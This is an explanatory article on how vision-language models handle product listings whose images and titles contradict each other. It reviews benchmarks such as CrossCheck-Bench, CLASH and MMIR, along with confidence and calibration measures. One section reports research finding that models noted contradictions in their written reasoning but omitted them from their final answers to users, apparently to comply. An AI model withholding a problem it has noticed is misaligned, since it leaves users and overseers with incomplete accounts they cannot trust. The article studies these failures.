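# When vision-language models confidently accept images and text that contradict each other

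## Conflicting inputs, confidence and hallucination: the basic terms

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together and answers in text. Many papers call it a multimodal large language model. Online marketplaces can use VLMs to check product listings, hospitals can use them to read scans, and offices can use them to read documents. The image and the text usually agree, but sometimes they contradict each other and the model answers as though they agreed.

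*CrossCheck-Bench* (Tian, Si and colleagues, 2025), a set of about 15,000 test questions based on shopping material, includes a plain example of conflicting inputs in an appendix. The image shows a red running shoe, the title reads "Men's Leather Oxford Dress Shoes", and the question is whether the two match.

The listing's text doesn't match its image, and a person sees that at once. This is a cross-modal conflict, in which an image and a text, given together, cannot both be true of the same thing. A model that answers "no" has flagged the conflict, while one that answers "yes" has given an affirmation, an answer that treats conflicting inputs as compatible. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses "pathological truth bias" for the form of affirmation in which models keep agreeing with statements that the image plainly contradicts.

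The model can respond in more ways if it is asked what kind of shoe the seller is offering, rather than whether the title and image match. It might answer "a running shoe", following the image and ignoring the title, or "a leather Oxford", following the title and ignoring the image. Either answer is silent side-taking, in which the model relies on one input without mentioning that the other contradicts it. A model's tendency to favour the image or the text in such cases is its modality preference. The answer "a red leather Oxford with a sporty sole" is again an affirmation, this time made by blending the two inputs into a shoe that neither describes. The model may also point out that the title and image don't belong together, even though the question didn't hint at a mismatch. This is spontaneous detection, and it is a harder test than the yes-or-no question, which already raises the possibility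 of a mismatch.

Researchers sort answers into roughly these categories, but their schemes differ in ways that affect what their figures mean. *CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025) pairs photographs with captions that are wrong in one detail and asks about that detail. Its multiple-choice version offers the image's answer, the caption's answer, a plausible answer found in neither, and a statement that the information conflicts. None of these options is an affirmation, so this version can measure only flagging and side-taking. *Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models a picture, a sound and a sentence that all disagreed. It left the answer open because the researchers expected a "conflict" option to push models towards reporting conflicts. A second model then sorted the answers into eight categories: three for following a single source, three for combining two sources,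 one for acknowledging the conflict (or listing all three sources without a conclusion), and one for answers that fit nothing in the input. The categories for combining two sources come closest to affirmation.

Even with good categories, a model's answer does not always show which failure occurred. Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, describe a real web shopping case in which OpenAI's GPT-4o told a user to buy an item labelled "Hawaiian Shirt for Men" whose photograph shows an ordinary t-shirt. The model may have relied on the title alone, or it may have used both the title and the photograph without registering the conflict. The customer ends up with the wrong shirt either way, but the two failures may need different fixes.

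### Where the image and the text meet

Vision-language models commonly have an image encoder, a language model and a connector between them. The language model represents each token, a short piece of text, as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The image must also be converted into vectors before the language model can use it.

The encoder first cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and computes a vector for each. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the numbers for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. An 896 × 896 pixel image divides into a 64 × 64 grid of 14 × 14 pixel patches, or 4,096 in all. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches then shrinks the grid to 16 × 16. The image of the running shoe becomes 256 visual tokens, while its title takes up perhaps ten text tokens.

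Next the connector, usually a small neural network, converts the visual vectors to the length and format of the word vectors. The language model then processes the visual tokens, the title and the question as one sequence. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors in Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, enter the model's context just as words do. Here the model can combine information from the image and the title through attention, the operation by which it draws on other tokens in the sequence when it processes each one.

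Finally the language model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, write the probability of a whole answer as a product:

$$P(y_0,\dots,y_n \mid v,x) = P(y_0 \mid v,x)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid v,x,y_0,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Here *v* stands for all visual tokens, *x* for all text tokens in the input and *y* for the tokens of the answer. Each new word therefore depends on the image, the input text and the words already written.

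No part of this chain is designed to compare the picture with the title and report the result. If the two are compared at all, it happens inside the language model as it predicts the next word. Flamingo, an early VLM, instead uses separate attention layers to bring image information into the text, and some experimental "native" models have no image encoder, but these designs also lack a dedicated comparison step.

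The answer also depends on how the program picks a word from the model's probabilities. Tian and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a "top-p" of 0.9, which are common settings. A temperature below 1 exaggerates the differences between probabilities. Top-p then keeps only the most likely words that together cover 90% of the total. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70 and "No" 0.30 on the shoe question. The temperature changes these to about 0.77 and 0.23, so the model prints "Yes" in about 77 of 100 runs and "No" in the rest. If "Yes" had started at 0.90, the temperature would have raised it to 0.96, top-p would have removed "No", and every run would have printed "Yes", so a user who sees a single "Yes" can't tell which case produced it.

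### Contradictory, implausible and missing information

*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources from which a model can take facts: the image, the text, and its background knowledge from training. Two sources conflict when they support facts that cannot both be true in the given context. In the shoe listing, the conflict is between the image and the text.

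Another example from the CrossCheck-Bench appendix, a luxury bag priced at $1, differs because nothing in the photograph contradicts the price. The listing looks suspicious only to someone who knows what such bags cost, and a model without that knowledge will miss the problem however carefully it compares the inputs. Wu and colleagues avoided this complication by choosing questions that a model can answer only from the material supplied. A model may still get such a question wrong by misreading the picture, but a lack of outside knowledge can't explain the error.

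*Visual Sanad* (Abtahi, Shahid and Maksud, 2026) tested conflict with background knowledge almost in isolation. Each of its 2,400 images shows an English verse from the Qur'an with a chapter-and-verse reference, and in 1,800 of them the reference is wrong. The models had to judge whether the verse and reference belong together. Every model could read the references, copying them out correctly at least 99.83% of the time. Yet the share of wrong references they accepted ranged from 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 99% for MiniCPM-V 4.5, a small open model. MiniCPM-V answered "valid" on 99.3% of all the images, so it barely distinguished right references from wrong ones. This also gave it a false alarm rate (the share of consistent inputs that a checker wrongly flags) of only 0.33%, so neither rate means much without the other.

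*Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (2025) further divides conflicts between image and text into conflicts over objects (the text mentions a cat, but the image has only a dog), attributes (a red apple versus a green one) and relationships (a cat on the table versus a cat on the floor). The shoe listing has an object conflict and probably an attribute conflict, because of the word "leather".

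Images can contain writing, which complicates any claim that models favor images or text. Piao and colleagues compared photographs with pictures of a written sentence, such as one stating that a cat is involved. When the accompanying sound was a spoken statement, Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that handles sound as well as images, followed the image in 49.7% of its answers if the image was a photograph, and in 12.7% if it was a sentence on a white background. Part of what looks like a preference for images is therefore a preference for photographs. This distinction matters for product listings, where pictures often carry labels and slogans.

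The input may also lack the answer to a question. If neither the picture nor the title gives the shoe's size, a model asked for the size should decline to answer. Popordanoska and colleagues distinguish such questions from conflicts, in which the input gives incompatible answers. A model can learn to decline when information is missing without ever comparing its inputs, so good performance on unanswerable questions is weak evidence that it will detect a contradiction.

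Tang and colleagues add that an input can contain a conflict that plays no part in the model's reasoning. They studied models that write out their reasoning at length, using examples designed to cause problems. In 78% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, the written reasoning relied at some point on incompatible facts. In the remaining cases, the contradiction was present in the input but not used in the reasoning.

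Hallucination is model output that the input or the facts do not support. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use the word only for confident errors, so they do not count a suitably hedged mistake as a hallucination.

### What "confident" can mean

Papers use "confidence" for at least three things, and a model can be high on one and low on another.

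Token confidence comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the words of its answer. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, takes the plain average over the answer's *T* tokens:

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here *x* is the whole input, including the image. The average is easy to compute but can hide uncertainty about the token that matters most. Suppose a model answers "Yes, the image matches the title." and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and each of the seven tokens after it (counting punctuation) 0.99. The average is 0.94, even though the model was much less sure of "Yes", the only token that determined the answer. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using only multiple-choice questions, taking the probabilities of the option labels and rescaling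 them to add up to one. This measures confidence in the answer more directly, but it works only for questions with fixed options. With either method, the score describes how strongly the model favours certain words given its input, and a high score doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

Verbalized confidence is the confidence rating a model outputs when prompted for one. Dang and colleagues requested a probability for every option, and these probabilities need not add up to 100%. When a model left out the number, they entered 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, so a few of the confidence values in their data are the researchers' own. Abtahi and colleagues asked for "low", "medium" or "high". MiniCPM-V 4.5 gave a wrong verdict marked "high" on 74.5% of all images. Its accuracy was 25.5%, so it marked nearly every wrong verdict "high".

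A model also conveys confidence through tone. "Yes, the image matches the title" sounds certain even though it contains no number. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses the term decisiveness for how certain an assertion sounds to a reader, based on phrases such as "possibly" or "for sure". Researchers often have another language model score it. Tone is an unreliable sign of a model's internal confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that the same hedging phrase accompanied quite different levels of internal confidence from one dataset to the next.

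This distinction matters for the shoe example. Tian and colleagues write that most models affirm implausible combinations "with high confidence", which is best read as a remark about tone, because they scored only whether answers were right and the shoe prompt doesn't ask for a confidence figure.

### Calibration and ranking

A numerical confidence score can be wrong in its level or in its ordering. Calibration concerns the level: of the answers given at 90% confidence, about 90% should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *N* answers into *M* groups by confidence, commonly ten equal bands between 0 and 1, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, with larger groups counting for more. In the notation of *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026):

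$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in group *m*, acc is the fraction of them that are right and conf is their average confidence. If a model gives 100 answers, all at 95% confidence, and 70 are right, the answers fall into a single group and the ECE is |0.70 − 0.95| = 0.25.

In practice, the gap between confidence and accuracy can be much wider. Ferdous darkened photographs of food until Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, got only 22% of four-option questions right, slightly worse than guessing. Its stated confidence still averaged 0.87, giving an ECE of 0.65.

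The usual measure of the ordering is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In the example of the 100 answers, every score is 95%, so no answer ranks above another and the AUROC is 0.5.

If the scores change slightly, so that the 70 right answers have 96% confidence and the 30 wrong ones have 92%, every right answer outranks every wrong one and the AUROC is a perfect 1. But the model is as overconfident as before, because its average confidence is still about 95% and its accuracy is still 70%, which keeps the ECE at about 0.25.

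A confidence threshold is a rule that accepts answers above a set confidence and sends the rest to a person. A threshold of 90% would accept all 30 errors, while one of 94% would send them all to a person. But nobody could know to choose 94% without first checking a batch of answers against the truth.

A score can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. Yona and colleagues describe one that is always 0.6 on a model that is right 60% of the time. *CALIBER* (2026) reports both ECE and AUROC for this reason. A wrong overall level of confidence is easier to correct than a bad ranking. Dang and colleagues shift all scores together until average confidence equals measured accuracy, but this keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't fix a bad ranking.

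Ferdous's results show the difference on real data. On undamaged photographs, Qwen2-VL-2B was right 99% of the time, and both its stated and its token confidence looked well calibrated, but the AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for token confidence. With about 100 photographs, however, 99% accuracy means a single wrong answer, so each AUROC depends on where that one answer ranks. The test under heavy glare is fairer because it has around 13 wrong answers. Token confidence still had the higher AUROC there, at 0.91 against 0.69 for stated confidence, though the sample is small.

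Whether an AUROC is good enough depends on how many correct answers a user is willing to lose. Yona and colleagues surveyed results for factual questions, mostly from text-only models, and found AUROCs mainly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time. At an AUROC of 0.71, a threshold strict enough to cut the error rate to 5% discards 52% of the correct answers. The loss is about 28% at 0.85 and falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95.

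Both measures require a prior decision about which answers are correct, and that decision is open to dispute when the inputs conflict. Suppose a model looks at the shoe listing and answers "a running shoe" with 95% confidence. Many tests use the image as the ground truth, so the answer would count as correct and the confidence as justified. Popordanoska and colleagues treat image and caption as equally valid and count an answer as correct only if it reports the conflict, so under their rule the same answer is a confident error.

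## Contradictions in product listings: what CrossCheck-Bench measured

Tian and colleagues, most of whom work at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, first posted CrossCheck-Bench in November 2025. They open the paper by warning that models "may confidently affirm incompatible clues", and later write that nearly all the models they tested did so. The benchmark's accuracy figures are useful, but they don't fully support the warning, because they include no measure of confidence and many of the questions aren't about contradictions between an image and a text.

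### From listings to questions

The researchers started with about 22,800 listings from large online marketplaces and used object detectors and language models to break each one into clues. Each clue records what it describes, whether it comes from the image or the text, an attribute, and that attribute's value. The running-shoe listing would yield one clue for the red colour in the image and another for the leather in the title. Listings have 12.7 clues on average.

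Next, GPT-4o searched the clues for places where image and text already disagreed. The team corrected these and checked 15% of the material by hand. They then inserted their own contradictions, such as a swapped price or a brand that doesn't belong to the product. Because they corrected the existing contradictions first, the researchers know the right answers. But the test includes only contradictions they thought of, whereas a dishonest seller will look for ones that reviewers tend to miss.

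The finished set has 14,690 questions in 15 tasks, which fall into three levels. Perception tasks need one skill, such as reading the text on a package, and their questions come from more than 45 templates. Integration tasks combine two or three skills. GPT-4o drafted these questions and people revised them. Reasoning tasks combine several clues with background knowledge or a marketplace rule, and experts wrote the questions.

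Three reviewers checked 40% of the questions for ambiguity and shortcuts, and flagged 12% of those for revision. On a separate 10% of the material, annotators agreed 92.6% of the time. The experts worked just over 450 hours in total, or about two minutes per question.

The difficulty levels are not fully independent of the results. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro voted on how difficult the material was, and experts overruled them in 18% of cases. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were then tested on the benchmark. If the models voted "reasoning" for whatever was hard for them, some of the drop at that level comes from how the material was sorted.

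### What the tasks ask

One perception task involves choosing a plausible price. In one question, the model gets the name and a picture of a pair of women's Dunlop wellingtons and must pick the most reasonable price from $7, $14, $28 and $56. As with the luxury bag priced at $1, this requires knowledge of what such things cost, which has little to do with perception in the ordinary sense.

An integration task concerns stock-keeping units (SKUs), the exact variants that a shop sells, such as one size of one bottle. The model gets a title and a picture for each of two items, then chooses between "same product", "different products" and "insufficient information". This is closer to checking text against images, although the model mainly compares two listings rather than the text and image within one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the second-best model overall, scored 48.2% on this task, the lowest of the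 13 models. It may have chosen "insufficient information" too often, but the published scores don't show which options the models picked.

In one of the reasoning tasks, the model sees a product's image and title and the name of a brand that software has detected. It has four options:

- the brand is the product's main brand;
- the brand is really there but irrelevant, for example on something in the background;
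- the product is piggybacking on the brand, for example because the brand doesn't make such items;
- the software detected the wrong brand.

A model that picks the first option when the third is right has accepted a false claim about the product, which is close to affirmation. The scores don't separate one kind of error from another, so again we can't tell how often this happened. It is also a little strange that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the smallest models tested, scored 80.9%, 17 points higher than the version with ten times as many parameters. One possible explanation is that the smaller model favors an option that happens to be right often.

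The table lists all 15 tasks. The column for the 13 models and the level averages are calculated from Tian and colleagues' published individual scores. The experts are seven annotators with experience in content moderation or online retail, who followed the same instructions as the models.

| Task | GPT-4.1 (%) | 13 models (%) | Experts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Perception* | | | |
| Do two logos belong to the same brand? | 68.2 | 68.3 | 94.5 |
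| Which brand is the product? | 89.9 | 75.9 | 98.1 |
| Is the main product identifiable? | 78.1 | 78.6 | 96.7 |
| Which text appears on the product? | 85.3 | 68.6 | 93.2 |
| Do video frames show a given product? | 71.1 | 68.3 | 88.5 |
| Which price is most reasonable? | 70.2 | 54.5 | 85.6 |
| Perception average | 77.1 | 69.0 | 92.8 |
| *Integration* | | | |
| Which brand is the product in a video? | 80.1 | 71.5 | 92.4 |
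| Which of four items is the same product? | 90.4 | 81.2 | 97.8 |
| Are two items the same exact variant? | 72.1 | 64.3 | 89.1 |
| Does the brand sell this kind of product? | 98.1 | 89.6 | 99.5 |
| Integration average | 85.2 | 76.7 | 94.7 |
| *Reasoning* | | | |
| Has the seller hidden the logo? | 67.8 | 62.3 | 85.2 |
| Has the seller hidden the logo in a video? | 65.4 | 54.4 | 82.1 |
| How does the brand relate to the product? | 74.7 | 71.4 | 94.3 |
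| Is a marked item for sale? | 75.7 | 68.4 | 92.8 |
| How does the brand relate to the product in a video? | 65.4 | 59.0 | 88.0 |
| Reasoning average | 69.8 | 63.1 | 88.5 |
| All 15 tasks | 76.8 | 69.1 | 91.9 |

### Allowing for guesses

A score means little until one knows what guessing would earn. Random answers to a yes-or-no question are right half the time, and random answers to a question with four options are right a quarter of the time. If *a* is a model's accuracy and *c* the accuracy of random guessing, the share of the distance from guessing to perfection that the model has covered is:

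$$\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

GPT-4.1 scored 65.4% on both of the reasoning tasks that use video, but random guessing would score higher on one task than on the other. The question about hidden logos is yes-or-no, so guessing would score 50%, and GPT-4.1 covered only 31% of the distance from there to a perfect score. The question about how a brand relates to a product has four options, so guessing would score 25%, and GPT-4.1 covered 54% of the distance.

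The other models did much worse at finding hidden logos in video. The nine models whose weights anyone can download all scored between 49.9% and 53.9%. If the questions were spread evenly over the tasks, each task would have about 980, and luck alone could move a score by about three points in either direction. Most of these nine scores are therefore hard to tell from coin-flipping. GPT-4.1-mini scored 54.0%, ByteDance's own Seed-1.6 57.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 66.3%, while the experts reached 82.1%.

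A model that always gives the same answer can also score 50% if half the videos contain a hidden logo, so accuracy can't distinguish it from a model that guesses at random. The difference is large for a marketplace, because a model that always answers "no" flags no sellers, while one that guesses at random flags some honest sellers and some dishonest ones. MiniCPM-V 4.5 behaved much like a model with one fixed answer on the Qur'an references, where it accepted nearly everything.

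These near-chance scores are the most striking in the benchmark, but they aren't evidence about cross-modal conflict. A seller who covers up a logo breaks a marketplace rule, and the violation is visible in the pictures even if no text contradicts them.

### Reasoning is hardest, but the decline isn't steady

All 13 models and the experts score highest on integration, so the averages in the table don't show the consistent fall in accuracy from perception to integration to reasoning that Tian and colleagues describe. GPT-4.1's accuracy, for example, rises from 77.1% on perception to 85.2% on integration, then falls to 69.8% on reasoning. The easy question about whether a brand sells a kind of product raises the integration average, but even without it the models average 72.4% on integration, compared with 69.0% on perception.

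The mistake seems to come from comparing the wrong numbers. Tian and colleagues cite a fall from 85.3% to 75.7% for GPT-4.1, but 85.3% is its score for reading text on a product and 75.7% is its score for judging whether a marked item is for sale. This comparison uses a single task to represent each "level", and choosing other tasks would have produced a rise. For InternVL3-78B, a large open model, they cite a fall from 71.5% to 64.0%, but 71.5% is its average over the whole benchmark.

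Eleven of the 13 models score lowest on reasoning. The other two, Seed-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, do slightly worse on perception. But the experts also find the reasoning tasks hardest. On average, the models trail the experts by 24 points on perception, 18 on integration and 25 on reasoning. The gap is nearly as large when they have to compare two logos or read a label as when they have to judge a seller's intentions, so these figures give little evidence that the models are especially weak at reasoning about conflicts.

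The human baseline also needs correcting. Tian and colleagues report an expert average of 95.2%, but the experts' scores on the 15 tasks average 91.9%. This reduces the experts' lead over GPT-4.1 from 18 points to 15. The gap is still wide, and no model matched the experts on any task.

Average reasoning accuracy rises with model size in all three families that CrossCheck-Bench tested at several sizes, contrary to the paper's statement that it stagnates or declines. Qwen2.5-VL goes from 59.3% with 7 billion parameters to 61.2% with 32 billion and 62.9% with 72 billion. Ovis2 goes from 54.0% to 57.2% to 62.2%, and InternVL3 from 63.0% to 67.4%. The Qwen2.5-VL results partly support the paper's point, because between the smallest and largest models reasoning improved by only 3.6 points while perception improved by 10.5. The other two families don't show this pattern.

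### Adding skills to a task

Tian and colleagues also pair simpler tasks with ones that need additional skills, and treat the drop in accuracy as the effect of having to combine skills. The next table gives these drops in percentage points, along with the experts' drops, which help show how much harder the second task in each pair is for anyone.

| From | To | GPT-4.1 | 13 models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
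| Brand in a picture | Brand in a video | 9.8 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Same product | Same exact variant | 18.3 | 16.9 | 8.7 |
| Brand sells this kind of product | Marked item is for sale | 22.4 | 21.2 | 6.7 |
| Brand sells this kind of product | Brand's relation to product | 23.4 | 18.2 | 5.2 |
| Brand sells this kind of product | Brand's relation to product in a video | 32.7 | 30.6 | 11.5 |

Two of the averages in the table differ from the published ones. Tian and colleagues give 15.8 points for the marked item and 23.6 for the brand's relation to the product in a single image, but neither figure follows from their main results, which the table uses.

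When a task moves from a picture to a video, the average model's score drops no more than the experts' does. In the other four comparisons, the models' scores drop roughly two to four times as much as the experts'. The reason for these larger drops is unclear because the paired tasks use different questions and differ in more than the added skill. For example, a model needs only one fact to answer yes or no when asked whether a brand sells running shoes. To say how a detected brand relates to a product, it must apply four definitions, some of them subtle. A model could have all the facts about the brand right and still misapply the definitions.

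The CrossCheck-Bench paper suggests that early mistakes, such as misreading a logo, carry over into later judgements. Its example is a listing on which a model answers the perception question correctly and the two harder ones wrongly, so there was no early mistake to carry over. One could test the idea by asking questions at all three levels about the same listings and counting how often a wrong answer at the first level precedes a wrong answer at the third. The paper also says that top models often fail to exceed 50% when a task needs all seven of the skills it defines, but none of the 15 tasks needs all seven.

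### The claim of high confidence

CrossCheck-Bench first describes confident affirmation as a risk in its introduction, citing two papers. One tests whether models report objects that aren't in a picture, and the other surveys the trustworthiness of language models. Neither studies images and text that conflict. A few paragraphs later, CrossCheck-Bench presents the risk as a finding, with nearly all models "affirming implausible combinations with high confidence".

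The results include no confidence scores, so the phrase could refer only to the tone of the answers. But the instructions for many tasks allow only a single letter or a yes or no, which leaves models no room to express hesitation.

The researchers could easily have made a rough measure of a model's confidence by asking it each question ten times and counting how often it gave the same answer. They used a temperature of 0.7, at which answers can vary from run to run. Ten identical wrong answers would have been some evidence of a confident error, and a six-to-four split would have been evidence against one.

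The word "affirming" is also questionable, because none of the five reasoning tasks requires the model to say directly whether an image and a text agree. Two are about hidden logos, two about the role of a brand, and one about whether an item is for sale. Noticing a conflict between title and picture may well help answer some of these questions, especially when a product piggybacks on a brand. But a model could equally give a wrong answer because it misperceived the image, didn't know the brand, or misunderstood a rule.

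The question about the running shoe and the leather Oxfords would have tested affirmation directly, but it appears only as a sample prompt in the appendix, and none of the 15 tasks includes it. The appendix lists it under skill A4, defined there as the ability to judge whether image and text refer to the same thing. In the main text, however, A4 is the ability to reason over several video frames, and the tasks that count towards it all use video. GPT-4.1's A4 score of 71.1% therefore measures how well it matches products across frames, not how well it handles mismatched titles.

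On modality preference, Tian and colleagues write that models favour prior beliefs over conflicting outside evidence, while their project page lists over-reliance on text as a main failure. Establishing either claim requires a test that shows which source a model followed, as CLASH does. Accuracy on the tasks here doesn't show this.

CrossCheck-Bench shows that VLMs from the first half of 2025 were poor substitutes for trained reviewers of product listings. The prompting and light tuning that the researchers tried improved the hardest skills by less than five points. The benchmark does not report how often models affirmed contradictory listings, and it provides no evidence about their confidence. The claim that models confidently accept contradictions may be true, but it needs support from other experiments.

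### Newer models on similar questions

Tian and colleagues revised the paper in February 2026, and it was published in the AAAI conference proceedings that March. The published abstract still gives the number of models as 13. A June 2026 copy of the project page says the dataset and code will be released "soon". Until they are public, outside researchers can't run newer models on the same questions or check the points above against individual answers. Two other Chinese companies have tested 2026 models on their own listings, and some of their questions are closer to the shoe example.

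*OxyEcomBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on about 6,300 questions from the retailer JD.com. One sample question shows a cosmetic product whose title describes it as body lotion, and asks directly whether the title matches the picture. The model can answer that the title is correct, that it gets the type of product wrong (the picture shows hand cream) or that it gets the brand wrong.

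A harder task in the same benchmark asks whether a merchant's published material is consistent with the product, often across several images. The average score is only 20.8 out of 100. Models miss small differences in colour or a missing accessory, and Liu and colleagues write that models often default to a "consistent" guess. This is affirmation in much newer models than those CrossCheck-Bench tested. But the observation comes from reading through errors, and they report no count. The score doesn't show how often models do this either, because it could be this low if most of the material were inconsistent and models kept answering "consistent", or if the question had many options.

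Newer models score higher on the wider group of compliance and quality checks that includes this task. GPT-4o averages 56.9, GPT-5.2 averages 66.6 and Gemini 3 Pro averages 74.5.

The most recent figures are also the most encouraging. *WeMM-Ecom* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models that Tencent trained for shopping on WeChat, and compares them with other open models on 28 tests, one of which covers mismatches between images and titles. On that test, the six large models in the main comparison score between 84.0 and 91.7 out of 100. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general-purpose model, scores highest, while Tencent's specialist model gets 87.4. So a model apparently doesn't need special training on shop data to do well on this test. However, the 28 tests use different scoring rules, so these scores shouldn't be compared directly with the percentages from CrossCheck-Bench.

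Much of the gap between 20.8 in one benchmark and around 90 in the other probably comes from how visible the mismatches are. A title that names the wrong kind of product is easier to catch than a slightly different shade or a missing charger. The different scoring may also account for some of the gap.

Xie and colleagues' smaller models did much worse on the mismatch test when they answered at once than when they wrote out their reasoning first. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 77.2 with reasoning and 38.5 without. The 2-billion version scored 82.7 and 62.3, while the 9-billion version scored almost the same either way, 85.7 and 85.6. Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model of the same size, still dropped from 80.2 to 70.1 without reasoning. The weakness of small models in this mode matters because a marketplace that screens millions of listings has good reason to prefer a small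 model that answers immediately.

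## Whether models mention a contradiction when nobody asks

A marketplace can ask a model directly whether a listing's title matches its picture. A shopper looking at the running shoe titled "Men's Leather Oxford Dress Shoes" is more likely to ask whether it is waterproof or what to wear with it. A good answer would start by pointing out the mismatch, even though the shopper didn't ask about it.

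To mention the mismatch unprompted, a model has to read the picture and the title correctly, compare them without being told to, and report the problem instead of simply answering. A direct question supplies the instruction to compare and makes "they don't match" an expected answer. A model that fails even then probably can't perceive or compare the details well enough. If it fails only when nobody asks, it can detect the mismatch but either doesn't check for it or leaves it out of the answer.

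Direct questions can also make a model look better than it is, because a model that reports a mismatch whenever asked will catch every listing that has one.

### The same pages with and without the question

Yan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Inconsistency Reasoning (MMIR)*, told models that a page contained an inconsistency and asked them to find it. They began with 521 web pages, slides, charts and posters. OpenAI's o1 proposed edits that would introduce an error, software made the edits, and human reviewers kept 534 of the results. In one example, a product has "Caffeinated" in its title and "Caffeine-free" in its description. In another, a graph labelled "50% growth" has flat bars.

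When the models answered in their own words, o1 found the planted error 51.4% of the time, GPT-4o 33.1%, and four small open models between 14% and 18%. o1 may have had an advantage because it proposed the errors itself. Lucky guesses can't explain much of these scores, since a page had about 25 elements on average and the model had to name the right one or the right pair. Accuracy fell as pages became more crowded, and every model had trouble with mismatched quantities. Prompting techniques raised accuracy by about five points at most.

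*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, then used 272 contradictory pages from this benchmark to test whether six models mention a contradiction with and without being asked. The researchers first gave the models an ordinary task that depended on the contradictory detail. On one page, for example, the title advertises a MAC lipstick, but the specification table gives the brand as Petansy. Another model judged whether each answer mentioned the problem. In a separate run, the researchers asked the models whether the page contained any inconsistency or contradiction regarding the task.

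| Model | Mentioned the contradiction unasked (%) | Confirmed it when asked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 25.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o | 32.4 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.8 | 3.3 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision-4B | 16.5 | 45.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 9.6 | 2.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 8.5 | 39.0 |

OpenAI's o3 mentioned a quarter of the contradictions unasked and confirmed three quarters when asked, so it seems to have been able to recognise many that it didn't mention. But all 272 pages contain a contradiction, which means "yes" is always the right answer. Without some consistent pages, we can't tell how many of those confirmations came from recognition rather than a readiness to say "yes".

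The other results fit this explanation less well. GPT-4o did slightly worse when asked. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 failed to confirm about 97% of the contradictions, which means they declared the pages consistent, apart from any answers the scoring software couldn't read. CrossCheck-Bench doesn't report how often models do this. Some of the contradictions, like the one about the lipstick, are between two pieces of writing on the same page, so the 97% doesn't only measure conflicts between images and text.

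Yan and colleagues conclude that models have the necessary skills but often suppress them to comply with the user. They base this mainly on totals that combine contradictions with missing objects, ambiguous references and impossible tasks. GPT-4o's total improves from 35.4% to 65.1% when it is asked, but none of the improvement comes from contradictions.

The researchers' second experiment gives better evidence that models leave out what they have noticed. The models wrote their reasoning and final answer in separate sections, and the researchers scored each one. On the contradictory pages, GPT-4o mentioned the contradiction 37.5 percentage points more often in its reasoning than in its answers. The gap was 35 points for o3, and the small open models showed little or none. GPT-4o therefore noticed at least 37.5% of the contradictions while reasoning, more than it confirmed when asked about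 them. Models may notice a contradiction more easily while working with the details than when answering a general question about a crowded page.

However, the format probably exaggerates the gap, because a model that has already written down a doubt in one section has less need to repeat it in the next. Across all four kinds of problem, GPT-4o raised the issue in 17.7% of its final answers in this format, half as often as when it wrote a single ordinary answer.

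### CLASH: photographs with one wrong detail

CLASH uses much simpler material, so a failure there is less likely to be due to a cluttered page. Popordanoska and colleagues at KU Leuven started from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with captions. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed one object or attribute in each caption and wrote a question about the changed detail. In one case, the photograph shows a red fire hydrant, the caption says it is yellow, and the question is what colour it is. After automatic checks, a person accepted or rejected each case. The final test set has 1,289 cases, 655 with a changed object and 634 with a changed attribute.

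Popordanoska and colleagues describe CLASH as a test of spontaneous detection, but the prompts in their appendix tell the model to choose or write "Conflicting information – cannot answer" if the image and the description contradict each other. This alerts the model to a possible contradiction and supplies the wording for reporting it. A shopper asking about a shoe wouldn't give that hint, so CLASH scores are probably higher than the same models would reach in ordinary use. The prompts also prescribe this response when one source lacks key information, so a model can give it without having found a contradiction.

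The table shows how some of the models answered, with the four-option version first. The last column gives the share of conflicts the models reported when they wrote their own answers to the same questions.

| Model | Chose "conflicting" (%) | Chose the image's answer (%) | Chose the caption's answer (%) | Reported a conflict in free-form answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 91.6 |
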